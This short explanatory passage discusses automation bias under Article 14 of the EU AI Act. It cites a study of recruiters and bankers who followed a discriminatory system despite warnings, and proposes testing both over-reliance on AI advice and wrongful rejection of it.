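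Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard. Researchers warned some recruiters and bankers in Germany and Italy about a discriminatory system, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that by focusing on providers the Act does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but the employer decides how much time a recruiter has for each application.

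Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance and does not require anyone to check whether professionals reject good advice. A test that measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would cover both errors, and would give the provider and the employer better evidence that oversight works than a record that staff had read a warning.
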